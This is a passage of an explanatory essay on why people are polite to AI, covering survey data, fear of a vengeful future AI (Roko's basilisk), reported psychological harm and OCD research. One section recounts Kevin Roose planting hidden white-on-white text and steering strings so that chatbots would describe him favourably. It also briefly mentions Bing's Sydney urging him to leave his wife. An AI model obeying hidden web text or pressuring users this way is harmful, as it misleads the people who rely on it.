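| Share who use AI | 51% | 45% |
| Share of AI users who are polite to it | 67% | 71% |
| Share of polite users who cite an uprising | 18% | 17% |
| Share of all AI users who cite an uprising | 12% | 12% |
| Approximate number of people | 31 | 28 |

Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* supports this reading. It reports that 55% of people are simply polite, 12% are polite because they fear an uprising, 20% skip politeness to save time and 13% think AI does not merit it. These figures add up to 100%, so each person apparently chose one of four answers. The two polite groups total 67%, and people who fear an uprising make up about 18% of them.

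Some reports applied the survey's 12% figure to the wrong group. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising?* gives it as a share of polite users, but the correct figure for that group is 18%. TechRadar calls it a share of "respondents", but about half the people surveyed did not use AI, so the share of all respondents is about 6%. The proportion of non-users in the United States has not changed much. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of adults there used no chatbot in February 2026.

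Tom's Guide also reported that the fear had fallen from 18% in the previous poll. That figure, a share of all respondents, is doubtful. Adding it to the 49% who were simply polite in the earlier poll gives 67%, the same total as in December, yet TechRadar reported that politeness in the United States had risen by three points. One of the earlier figures must be wrong, so they are weak evidence that the fear has declined.

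The 12% represents only about 60 people. Even if the sample were random, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 15% of AI users.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Polite users apparently had two reasons to choose from, that courtesy is nice or that the robots might rise up. People who say "please" from habit or to get better answers had no option that fit, and some people may have picked the robot answer because it was funnier. Tom's Guide itself called the fear "tongue-in-cheek". The format could also undercount people who are polite partly out of caution, because someone motivated mostly by niceness and slightly by caution would choose niceness. The survey shows that many people know the idea well enough to give it as their reason, but not how many would stop saying "please" if they were sure that no AI would ever judge them.

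### What people report and what they type

Many more people expect their past treatment of AI to matter one day than give that as their reason for being polite. In June 2024, 39% of 2,000 Americans thought that past behaviour towards AI would one day be "taken into account somehow", according to Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*. "Somehow" could cover a company's customer records as well as the judgment of a superintelligence. Among polite respondents, 68% said their reason was that it was "just my way", and 29% said everyone deserves manners, human or not. If each person gave one reason, at most 3% gave a different one, such as insurance. The respondents were volunteers from online panels who earned small rewards, and the pollsters did not weight the results to match the population.

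Newer polls have mostly measured how many people are polite to AI rather than why, and the results vary a great deal with the question. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* describes a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025. In that survey, 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you", 18% always did and 17% never did. When Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American office workers who use AI in March 2026, 86% said they use those words, though only 27% do so every time. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reported a figure close to Future's.

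One of the office workers wanted to be polite so that "I'll be remembered positively when our robot overlords take over". Talker Research called this "survival humor" and did not say how many others gave similar answers.

Habit must explain some of the courtesy. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reported a poll of 1,500 British adults by the greeting-card company Moonpig, in which 23% said they thanked AI tools such as ChatGPT and 27% said they thanked their in-car navigation. Presumably few people thank a satnav as insurance against a future AI.

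People who thank chatbots also swear at them, which anyone seriously worried about a machine remembering insults would try to avoid. Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, found that nearly 70% of users had sworn at a chatbot out of frustration. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* notes that users often switch between rudeness and kindness within one conversation. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found a lower figure, about a third of American chatbot users.

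All these figures are self-reported. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at behaviour in nearly 250,000 conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 25 April and 9 May 2026. An AI model classified the user's tone in each conversation into one of five categories.

| Tone | Meaning | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
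| Rude | Hostile, dismissive or demeaning | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands, nothing to soften them | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual polite words | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

Part of the gap between 6% and 86% comes from counting different things. The polls counted people who are ever or often polite, whereas Shao and colleagues gave each conversation a single label, so a user who wrote one "please" among many curt commands might count as blunt. The labels may also contain errors. The researchers checked the labeling method on only ten conversations, taken from another set of chats. The AI model's labels matched human judgment 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote its instructions until the labels matched on all ten. They did not report testing the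 final instructions on new examples.

Still, the 6% figure would have to be far too low for most conversations to be polite or deferential. Even if every polite or deferential conversation were an attempt at insurance, about 94% of conversations would not be.

### Altman's remark and other jokes

Jokes about being polite to ChatGPT as insurance appeared within weeks of its release. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes a December 2022 post telling anyone who did not say "please" and "thank you" to the chatbot that they had clearly never seen a science-fiction film. By March 2023, Capelouto (2023), in *Should we be polite to ChatGPT?*, called it a "common half-joking refrain" that ChatGPT would one day become sentient and remember who had been nice.

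The most quoted version comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 15 April 2025, a user of the social network X wondered how much OpenAI had lost in electricity costs from people saying "please" and "thank you". Latin Times quotes Altman's reply the next day as "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know".

Altman's reply contained no calculation and mentioned no threat, but later accounts made it more definite. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a study of how people address chatbots, quotes him as saying that politeness costs OpenAI tens of millions "annually", a word he did not use. In *Should You Thank Your AI?* (2025), the philosopher Evan Arnet wondered whether Altman had meant more than ordinary manners. "You never know" is the language of a hedge, but Altman was answering a flippant question in ten words, which is too little to establish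 what he believes.

The press release for Grimes's 2018 song "We Appreciate Power" promised that listeners' offspring would be safer from deletion, but this is even weaker evidence. Business Insider attributes the text to her record label, 4AD. According to Brown, writing for the website Inverse, the release presents the song as the work of an imaginary "Pro-A.I. Girl Group Propaganda machine" inspired by the North Korean band Moranbong. The label was using a parody of propaganda to advertise a record. The promise shows that by 2018 a publicist could expect an audience to enjoy the idea of flattering a future AI, but it isn't evidence of whether Grimes herself feared one.

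### Could a later AI find out how someone behaved?

Roko's argument depended on an AI influencing people who lived before it existed. Text that people write now can also influence later AIs through ordinary causation, because companies train models on it. For courtesy to protect someone this way, a record of it has to survive, stay linked to that person and reach a later AI, which then has to treat the person better because of it.

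Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, found that at least a reputation can spread this way. In February 2023 he published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The story was widely covered. By 2024 he had noticed that chatbots from other companies described him with suspicion, and one of Meta's models produced a tirade that included "I hate Kevin Roose". The models had most likely learned from articles linking his name with Sydney's troubles, and a model can reproduce hostile language about someone without holding a grudge.

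Roose then tried to repair his reputation. He put flattering text about himself on his website, in white letters on a white background so that machines could read it without human visitors seeing it. He also tried strings of characters designed to steer chatbots' answers. Within days, some chatbots were describing him more warmly.

Companies do not train new models in a few days, so the chatbots were probably searching the web and reading his page before they answered. That would have left any association from their training in place. This was also one man's informal test, and chatbots' answers to the same question vary from one attempt to the next. Still, favourable text seemed to help, and anyone can write that about themselves. If an AI forms its view of people from such text, good publicity will help a person more than courtesy will.

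Most courtesy to AI takes place in private chats. A company may use these chats to train a later model, but training adjusts a model to patterns across huge numbers of conversations. One person's thanks might shift the model very slightly toward politeness, though they would not normally leave it with a record of who was polite. One office worker in Talker Research's 2026 poll had this smaller effect in mind and wanted AI to learn good manners from them.

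Stored conversations could identify individuals more directly. The study of Claude users shows that judging politeness is now easy, since an AI model graded the user's manners in almost every conversation. Anthropic's system anonymised the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results, but a company that kept the originals with account names could produce a list of individuals.

*Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026) describes BadClaude, a tool that lets users crack an animated whip across Claude's window to interrupt it and tell it to hurry. The developer's published plans jokingly include a running count of each user's whippings, so that robots will know whom to take revenge on.

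A record of how politely people spoke to AI would matter only to a future AI with a reason to use it. Such an AI would gain nothing by punishing people for past rudeness, for the same reasons that apply to Roko's argument, but it might want to know whom to trust. Politeness would be poor evidence of trustworthiness, because typing "please" is easy for trustworthy people and schemers alike, and a schemer who has heard the joke about politeness as insurance has more reason to do it. An AI that held a blunt tone against people would also be holding it against nearly everyone.

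Someone could accept all this and still be polite as a hedge, because it takes so little time. If typing "please" takes half a second and a person does it ten times a day for ten years, the total is about five hours. If the punishment were as bad as losing 50 years of life, those five hours would be worthwhile as long as the chance that politeness would prevent it was above roughly 1 in 86,000.

That chance is smaller than the probability of a hostile AI, because the AI must also have the person's records, judge people by their manners and be fooled by courtesy offered as insurance. One must then subtract the chance of an AI that prefers users who leave out the courtesies. Long prompts use electricity, as the question to Altman implied, and an AI that disliked waste might prefer users who kept their requests short. There is so little evidence about any of these chances that the calculation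 gives no clear answer, and even the five hours are extra time only for someone who would not have been polite anyway.

### Writing for AI readers

A few writers deliberately use the same causal route, and do so under their own names. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he now writes partly for AI. He expects AI systems to become some of an author's most attentive readers, and thinks they could help an author's ideas outlive the author. Gwern, the LessWrong user who doubted that many people there took the basilisk seriously, compared writing to voting in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Future models learn from what people publish, so people who publish nothing give up their say in what the models become.

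Cowen wants to be understood and remembered, and Gwern wants to influence how AI turns out. Neither reason involves punishment, and both would still hold if no AI ever judged anyone. Their writing is also far more likely to have an effect than private courtesy, because each has published a great deal over many years under one name, which in Gwern's case is a pseudonym. The Spiralists who wrote manifestos for the next generation of models tried something similar with a smaller audience.

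*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future AI that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to appeasement. It "respectfully" implores the AI to spare life on Earth and gives practical reasons. Destroying the biosphere and restoring it later might take more resources than leaving it alone, and resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust whoever had destroyed them. The tone is deferential, but the request covers everyone and does not seek better treatment for the people who wrote it. An AI capable of acting on the letter could probably work out these reasons for itself, so at most it might learn from the letter what some humans wanted.

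### Reasons for courtesy that need no threat

People have reason to treat chatbots decently even if no vengeful machine ever exists. Yaniv Regev's essay on BadClaude borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people owe nothing directly to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people. Regev argues that someone who enjoys whipping Claude is likewise practising contempt on something that talks like a person, whether or not Claude feels anything.

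The psychologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar case in Scientific American. She calls politeness to AI a sign of respect for oneself and worries that people who get used to commanding AI will speak to one another the same way. Some parents had already complained that barking orders at voice assistants made their children less respectful. In 2018 Google added a feature that encouraged children to say "please", and Amazon added a similar one.

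The weak point in Regev's argument is the claim that the habit spreads. People made the same prediction about violent video games, and Regev concedes that decades of research did not confirm it. He replies that a player has no relationship with a character who exists to be shot, whereas people confide in chatbots every day. The distinction is reasonable, but he offers no study of chatbot users to support it. His argument is also mainly about cruelty, so it gives people a much stronger reason not to torment a chatbot for fun than to add "please" to a request for a spreadsheet formula.

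*How To Do Things With Prompts* offers an argument against being polite to a chatbot. Among people, a blunt request can threaten the other person's standing, which linguists call "face". Politeness protects it and so keeps others willing to cooperate. A chatbot has no face to lose, so on this view the user gains nothing by protecting it. Politeness might still improve the answers. Researchers at Waseda University and the RIKEN institute in Tokyo found that moderately polite prompts produced better responses, while excessive flattery could make them worse. The models they tested are now more than two years old, but a user can check the effect on a current one in a few minutes.

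A more concrete reason to be polite is that the chatbot may be a person. Autumn Edwards, who studies human-machine communication, told Scientific American that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots because customers expect less of a machine. Some of those workers reported horrific psychological effects from what customers said to them.

Concern for the AI itself is a separate, disputed reason for politeness. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. It applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*,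 2026). TechSpot reported that by December he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous" because, he argued, models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Neither position relies on a future AI taking revenge. But if Suleyman is right about the training, it could help create the kind of AI that precautionary politeness is meant to please, one that cares how people treat it.

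## What psychological harm has been reported?

A small number of people have reported harm, mostly fear, obsessive worry and lost sleep. Nearly all the evidence is testimony: a few first-hand posts, some second-hand remarks and unpublished letters. The most serious account, by a former MIRI researcher, describes a psychotic episode full of ideas about hell and destroying the world, but she feared creating hell, not being punished for failing to help an AI. No report shows that the basilisk made a healthy person ill.

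### The person with the nightmares

The earliest report is Roko's second-hand remark in the 2010 thread that someone at SIAI (later MIRI) had terrible nightmares about the idea. In 2021, another LessWrong user posted a message from that person on their behalf. The person said they had sometimes been anxious about acausal blackmail, timeless decision theory and the possibility of living in a simulation, but not about the basilisk in particular. They would not have called it a nervous breakdown, and said people around them would have noticed little out of the ordinary. The anxiety had not troubled them for about a decade.

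They also said that some of it came before their time at SIAI, so Roko's post cannot have started it. They may remember it less sharply after eleven years, but nobody else was in a better position to describe it.

Other people's versions became more dramatic. An article in the *Observer* repeated a rumour that the forum had removed the thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. By 2021 Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said that, according to Yudkowsky, several readers had had nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator argued that the cited sources did not support this and that the claim was a garbled version of Roko's sentence about nightmares. Another user found that one of the sources did attribute a similar claim to Yudkowsky, but without quoting him.

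In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky claimed damage to "at least some readers", but he did not say how many or what had happened to them.

A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* said that someone who had been "hideously upset" by the idea had extremely strong emotions and a tendency to both anxiety and obsession. The commenter was disputing a suggestion in *Slate* magazine that belief in the basilisk had to do with autism. The person described may be the one from SIAI, but the commenter did not identify anyone or explain how they knew. If it is the same person, "hideously upset" is much stronger than that person's own description.

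### Roko's regret

When Roko briefly returned to LessWrong a few months after the deletion, he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." *Roko's basilisk* also quotes him wishing he had never followed the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism. He thought a moment of carelessness with these ideas could expose people to enormous "potential self-harm," and put the probability at about 1 in 500.

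People do not usually estimate the probability of distress they already feel, so Roko was probably thinking of a future punishment. If so, he still took some version of the threat seriously months after everyone had told him it was wrong. He had also lost his place on the forum after a public scolding, which could explain some of his regret. By 2020 he was arguing that the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager also defeats the basilisk.

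### Letters and posts from frightened readers

RationalWiki's editors received emails from LessWrong readers who were frightened by the basilisk and could not discuss it on the forum. The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk said he did so because he could not keep answering people one by one, and that the emails then stopped. The article may have reassured people, or they may have had less reason to write. Nobody else can check how many emails there were or how ill the writers sounded. The emails also support the editors' criticism of LessWrong, although the editors responded with practical advice.

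According to *Roko's basilisk*, many of the people badly affected believe that an exact simulation of a person is that person, so they expect to feel the torture themselves. Without that belief, they might pity the copy but would have less to fear. The editors also report that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct them. This is the clearest report of anyone wanting to hide because of the threat, but it is second-hand and does not establish that anyone went through with it.

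*How do people stop spiraling about Roko's basilisk* is a first-hand report on LessWrong by someone who opened a new account because they expected ridicule. They felt so much dread that they could not sleep some nights. As superintelligence came to seem more plausible to them, so did the idea that they were already living in a simulation where an AI was testing them. They could not tell whether the AI would punish people for resisting its blackmail or for giving in to it, and described the result as "existential paralysis".

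The poster also asked what ordinary people should do if they cannot meet the blackmailer's demands, since only a small minority are building advanced AI and nobody else has much influence. Fear of punishment does not always lead to appeasement, because a frightened person may not know what would satisfy the AI.

Most of the replies offered counterarguments. One person wrote that they had "never really spiralled" and that the counterarguments came easily. Another thought some people cannot make peace with an idea until they can answer every objection to it. That resembles existential obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with existential OCD typically spend hours on unanswerable questions and may become extremely anxious and depressed, according to IOCDF's *To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession*. The poster did not mention a diagnosis, and a forum post is not enough to make one.

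Similar distress can come from a different fear. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an English literature graduate described spending every free second looking up predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The searching sounds compulsive, but the writer feared AI doom, which would affect everyone whether or not they had helped. A survey that measured only anxiety about AI would group this writer with people who fear the basilisk and people who are worried about their jobs.

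### Jessica Taylor's psychotic episode

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described having a psychotic break in October 2017, after she had taken psychedelics to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression and was still recovering four years later.

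During the episode she believed that she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers, and was in a hell of her own making. For several days she barely moved because she feared that moving would hurt the people around her. She called this scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done wrong.

Taylor traced some of these beliefs to her work. Colleagues had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that public discussion could bring it sooner and make it more dangerous. She spent more than a year considering whether a blog post could help destroy the world, and then came to believe that she could destroy it through "subtle mental movements". She had also come to feel that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job.

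She gave more detail that December in *Occupational Infohazards*. People at MIRI thought an AI was unlikely to torture astronomical numbers of people, but that the possibility was bad enough to affect their plans, so she considered thinking about such scenarios part of her job. She was supposed to prevent anyone from building that kind of AI, which meant imagining how a person might do it, and during her psychosis she came to see herself as that person.

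Roko's argument was part of the background to Taylor's account. She wrote that MIRI's leaders studied mathematical models of agents that commit themselves in advance and extort one another, and that they kept the details secret, in line with Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko's post. She also had what she called paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her, though she would have bet heavily against it, and she thought about how different decision theories would respond to a threat at gunpoint. In that fantasy the threat came from a person she knew, and giving in would have meant keeping quiet about MIRI.

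Taylor thought the main problem was being exposed to frightening ideas she couldn't discuss. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, and she felt pressure not to criticise the organisation in public. The more she could talk about her experiences, the calmer she felt. The people who emailed RationalWiki also had nowhere on the forum to discuss their fear, which fits her explanation. But the secrecy Taylor described came from her employer and its leaders, not from a forum rule, and she was under many other pressures.

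Taylor also reported that at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR had spent time in psychiatric institutions. She mentioned two suicides in the wider community, one of them the 2018 death of LaSota's associate. The other person had published an essay some months before their death that discussed the basilisk among several other dark subjects. The essay shows that the person had been thinking about the idea, but not whether or how much it contributed to their death.

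### The dispute over what caused it

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in a comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Taylor had left out the most important cause. He wrote that she belonged to an informal group around a former head of MIRI. In his account, the group saw ordinary society as corrupt and encouraged people to break free of it through harsh conversations and, at least sometimes, large amounts of psychedelics. He thought most and perhaps all of the psychotic episodes around 2017 involved people from this group or the Zizians. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of these claims.

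Alexander later added an update after speaking to the man he had blamed, who denied it. They agreed there had been a cluster of related cases in one part of the community, but that the man might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that the man's ideas had spread through other people. One person from the cluster replied that the main cause of their psychosis was casual drug use, and that the man had told them off for it.

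Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked much with him. She wrote that two other people who had talked with him and become psychotic did not consider him the main cause. At least two former MIRI employees had also had psychotic episodes without much contact with him or LaSota. She listed many other influences, including Alexander's novel *Unsong*, which has a vivid chapter set in hell.

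Some of Taylor's former colleagues also questioned her account of MIRI. She wrote that her manager, Nate Soares, had told her the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and had encouraged her to work out how they fitted together. Soares replied that he had not considered this likely and had not expected either of them to succeed. Another person, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, described a very different experience but did not call hers false.

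Taylor is the best source on what she believed during the episode, but she cannot know what would have happened without the job, the drugs or the lost sleep. She lost days of sleep, which can trigger psychosis by itself. Alexander is a psychiatrist, but he wrote as a member of the community, not as her doctor. They disagree about an employer, a social circle and drugs, and neither presents the basilisk as the main cause.

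In one other first-hand report, a post that LessWrong's moderators rejected, someone described a stay in hospital and two episodes that doctors had called manic. The writer felt they had broken free of a "thought spiral" about the basilisk, but still believed that people live in a simulation run by an AI. It is unclear whether the basilisk was part of the episodes or a separate worry.

| Harm | Report | First-hand? | About punishment by a future AI? |
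|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive fear | The person from SIAI | Yes | Partly, through acausal blackmail in general |
| Intrusive fear and sleep loss | The LessWrong poster with "existential paralysis" | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt about not doing enough | Taylor, who felt the alignment problem was her job alone | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal | Users who wanted to erase evidence of their lives | No, from RationalWiki's editors | Yes |
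| Psychotic episode, with sleep loss | Taylor | Yes | No, she feared causing hell |
| Manic episodes | The writer of the rejected post | Yes | Unclear |

Guilt is the least well documented of these harms. Taylor felt she should be doing more, as frightened readers of Roko's argument might be expected to feel, since it threatens people who give too little. But she felt this because she thought the world depended on her. During her psychosis, she felt guilty about doing harm, similar to LaSota's fear of being "net negative".

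### Does the idea cause the distress?

The 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers is the only source of numbers. Of the 1,606 people who answered whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Even a moment's unease counted as a yes. A separate question covered the longest time they had spent worrying about it.

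| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| More than a month | 8 | 0.5% |

Of the survey respondents who reported worrying, 88% did so for no more than an hour. The survey's analyst put the figure at 93.8%, but that included people who had never worried. The answers are also inconsistent, since 804 people said how long they had worried but only 331 said they had ever been anxious. Some people probably counted time spent thinking about the argument as worry.

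Brief unease was therefore fairly common among these readers, and lasting worry was rare. The survey could have missed some of the worst cases, because badly frightened people might have left the community or avoided a questionnaire with a section on the basilisk. Eight people is also too few to say much about who worries for months.

Anxiety about the basilisk was much more common among respondents with anxiety disorders, and especially those with OCD. It was also more common among autistic respondents, but by a smaller margin. People with schizophrenia were less likely than others to report it, though the analyst thought this might be due to chance, given the small numbers. The pattern suggests that vulnerable readers react more strongly, which fits the commenter's description of an anxious and obsessive person.

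Vulnerable people may also be more likely to come across the argument. LessWrong attracts people who want to understand and improve how their minds work, and some users have suggested that this draws in people who already have psychological problems. The survey did find unusually high rates of depression, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder among its respondents. A high rate of distress on the forum would therefore not show that its ideas caused it.

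The idea could still be harmful despite this selection effect. Someone prone to obsessive worry might have worried just as much about something else if they had never heard of the basilisk. But the basilisk could also be worse for them than most subjects, because it presents thinking about the threat as dangerous. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how anxious people were before and after they heard the argument. The survey asked people only once, and none of the personal accounts cites a clinical case report that could provide this information.

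## Why can the fear persist in someone who rejects the argument, and what helps?

A person can reject the basilisk argument and still be afraid of it, because people often fear things they consider very unlikely, as many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) do. Checking and asking for reassurance relieve their fear for a while but also keep it going. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people who fear germs, burglars, violent impulses and damnation. Applying their findings to fear of a future AI is an inference. The findings would fit only some of the people who worry about it, since most of the worry reported in the 2016 LessWrong survey was brief.

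### Scrupulosity and the relief that feeds it

OCD affects about 2% of adults. The International OCD Foundation's *What is OCD & Scrupulosity?* defines obsessions as unwanted, intrusive thoughts, images or urges that cause intense distress. Compulsions are what a person does, outwardly or in their head, to get rid of the obsession or the anxiety.

In scrupulosity, the obsession is moral or religious. *From Doubt to Direction* (Mathews and Sarawgi, 2025), a review mainly about young patients, translates the word as "fearing sin where there is none". A scrupulous person might repeat a prayer until it feels perfect, or keep asking a priest whether a passing thought was a sin. Estimates of how many OCD patients have such symptoms range from 5% to 33%.

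The prayer calms the person, which makes them more likely to pray again when the fear returns. They also never find out whether the fear would have faded without it. Because the compulsion looks like devotion, they may not want to give it up. In one study that Mathews and Sarawgi cite, about 20% of people with scrupulosity thought the condition enhanced their religious experience, while about 70% said it interfered with their observance or their relationship with God. Scrupulous people also tend to see God as more vengeful, though it is unclear whether this view causes their distress or results from it.

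Fear of a future AI could follow the same course. The obsession would be the thought of being punished, and the compulsion might be rereading rebuttals or mentally apologising to the AI. Appeasement could also be a compulsion. Someone who donates to an AI project to quiet the fear may feel better for a while, but has no way to tell how much would be enough.

### Responsibility, dangerous thoughts and doubt

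Research cited by Salkovskis (1999) in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder* shows that at least 90% of people have unwelcome thoughts, and that the content of these thoughts is indistinguishable from that of clinical obsessions. He argues that a thought becomes an obsession when someone interprets it as a sign that they may be responsible for harm to themselves or others. Responsibility here means believing that one's own power is "pivotal to bring about or prevent" a terrible outcome.

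Lopatka and Rachman (1995), in *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking*, tested this idea on 30 people with OCD by raising and lowering how responsible they felt. When they felt less responsible, their discomfort and urge to check declined significantly. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the researchers changed how responsible people felt instead of only measuring it.

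Roko's argument could easily produce an inflated sense of responsibility. The AI it describes would punish people for what they fail to do, and people with OCD tend to think that failing to prevent harm is morally as bad as causing it, according to *Are Responsibility Beliefs* (2015). Anyone who believes that hearing the idea is dangerous will also feel responsible for keeping it from others, as LaSota did when she refused to describe her basilisks to her friends.

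Salkovskis also explains why low odds may not reassure people. Their anxiety depends on how awful an outcome would be as well as how likely it seems, so they can call a fear senseless and still feel driven to prevent the outcome. Pascal's mugging formalizes the same reaction by multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. Fears about the distant future are also hard to disprove. Someone who worries about burglars can come home and find the house untouched, but someone who fears hell (one of Salkovskis's examples) or an AI that nobody has built never gets such evidence.

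Inflated responsibility may be a particular problem among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some scrupulous members think the movement attracts people like them. One said it made them feel responsible for things they would never have taken on alone, including the entire future. A vegan might keep searching for ways to make their diet completely free of cruelty, or a donor might feel so undeserving of their money that they become compulsively frugal. The movement's emphasis on priorities can also help, because setting priorities means accepting that some things will not get done. These personal impressions do not establish that scrupulosity is more common among effective altruists than elsewhere.

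Another mechanism is thought-action fusion, the belief that thinking about something is close to doing it. Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman (1996), in *Thought-action fusion in obsessive compulsive disorder*, distinguished the belief that thinking about a disturbing event makes it more likely from the sense that having an unacceptable thought is as immoral as acting on it. On their questionnaire, obsessional groups scored higher, especially on the belief that thinking about harm to others makes it more likely.

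Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) created such a belief in the laboratory in *Thought–action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*. They connected 19 people to a fake brain-recording machine and told them that thinking of the word "apple" could give someone else an electric shock. According to Hezel, Stewart and colleagues, in *Clarifying the thought-action fusion bias in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, participants were told they could prevent the shock by quickly pressing a button, and they tried to after about half of their apple thoughts. After 15 minutes, the participants reported more apple thoughts, more discomfort and more effort to resist them than 26 controls.

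The experiment was small and short, and the supposed victim was someone other than the participant. But it closely parallels the basilisk, because an ordinary word became distressing once people believed that thinking it had consequences. A person can fear the basilisk without a general tendency to believe that thoughts have consequences, because the argument includes the claim that thinking about the AI in enough detail gives it a reason to punish you.

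Hezel and colleagues also asked people to compare their own thoughts with other people's. On questionnaires, people with OCD rated their own thoughts as more dangerous, but a behavioural test did not show this difference. People with social anxiety gave similar questionnaire answers, so the tendency is not unique to OCD. Someone who thinks this way might accept that thousands of people have read about the basilisk without coming to harm, yet still believe they are the exception.

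Intolerance of uncertainty makes this worse. *Associations between childhood trauma, intolerance of uncertainty, and symptom severity* reports that OCD patients found uncertainty harder to bear than healthy people did. The difference was larger for inhibitory anxiety, in which doubt stops a person from acting, than for anxiety about what might happen. Inhibitory anxiety resembles the "existential paralysis" of the LessWrong poster who could not tell whether to obey the AI or resist it. The study does not show that intolerance of uncertainty causes OCD, and *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* describes this intolerance as a feature of other anxiety disorders too.

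Decision theory cannot remove all doubt, because nobody has proved that acausal blackmail is impossible. The most an expert can honestly say is that it is almost certainly impossible. That satisfies most readers, but not someone who cannot bear uncertainty.

### Trying not to think about it

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say whatever came into their heads and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of the bear and then five minutes trying to think of it. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

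Students still thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. When they were free to think of it, those who had begun by suppressing the thought rang the bell or mentioned the bear about 22 times, compared with about 16 times for those who had begun by thinking of it. This later increase became known as the rebound effect.

The rebound effect is much less certain than its fame suggests. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies comparing people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and it is positive if the people who suppressed the thought had it more.

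| When researchers measured the thought | *d* |
|---|---|
| During suppression, with no other demands on the mind | −1.38 |
| During suppression, with extra mental load | 0.34 |
| Afterwards (the rebound effect) | 0.19 |

The rebound was small, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report inflated effects. People who tried to suppress the thought without extra mental load had it far less often than people who concentrated on it. But those who tried to suppress it while memorising a number, working under time pressure or in pain had it more often than people who were trying to have it.

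Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, concludes that healthy people can often suppress a thought. In one type of experiment, participants learn pairs of words and then practise keeping one word out of mind when they see the other. They later remember the suppressed words less well. But this effect was not significant among people with psychological disorders or milder symptoms of them, and Niczyporuk notes that suppression appears not to work for people with OCD.

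Yudkowsky's 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailing AIs in sufficient detail would therefore do most readers little harm, since they can drop the subject. But a rule like "do not think about it in detail" is badly suited to someone prone to obsession, because it implies that thinking is dangerous and that the reader is responsible for preventing it. The rule doesn't specify how much detail is too much, so an anxious reader has to keep checking whether they have broken it, which they can do only by bringing the thought back to mind. They may also be trying to follow the rule while stressed, and Wang and colleagues list stress as a form of mental load.

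Rassin, Muris and colleagues (2000), in *Relationships between thought-action fusion, thought suppression, and obsessive-compulsive symptoms*, found some support for this sequence in questionnaires from 173 students. The answers fitted a model in which thought-action fusion leads people to suppress thoughts, and suppression then leads to obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but questionnaires of this kind cannot establish which came first.

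### How an evening of checking might go

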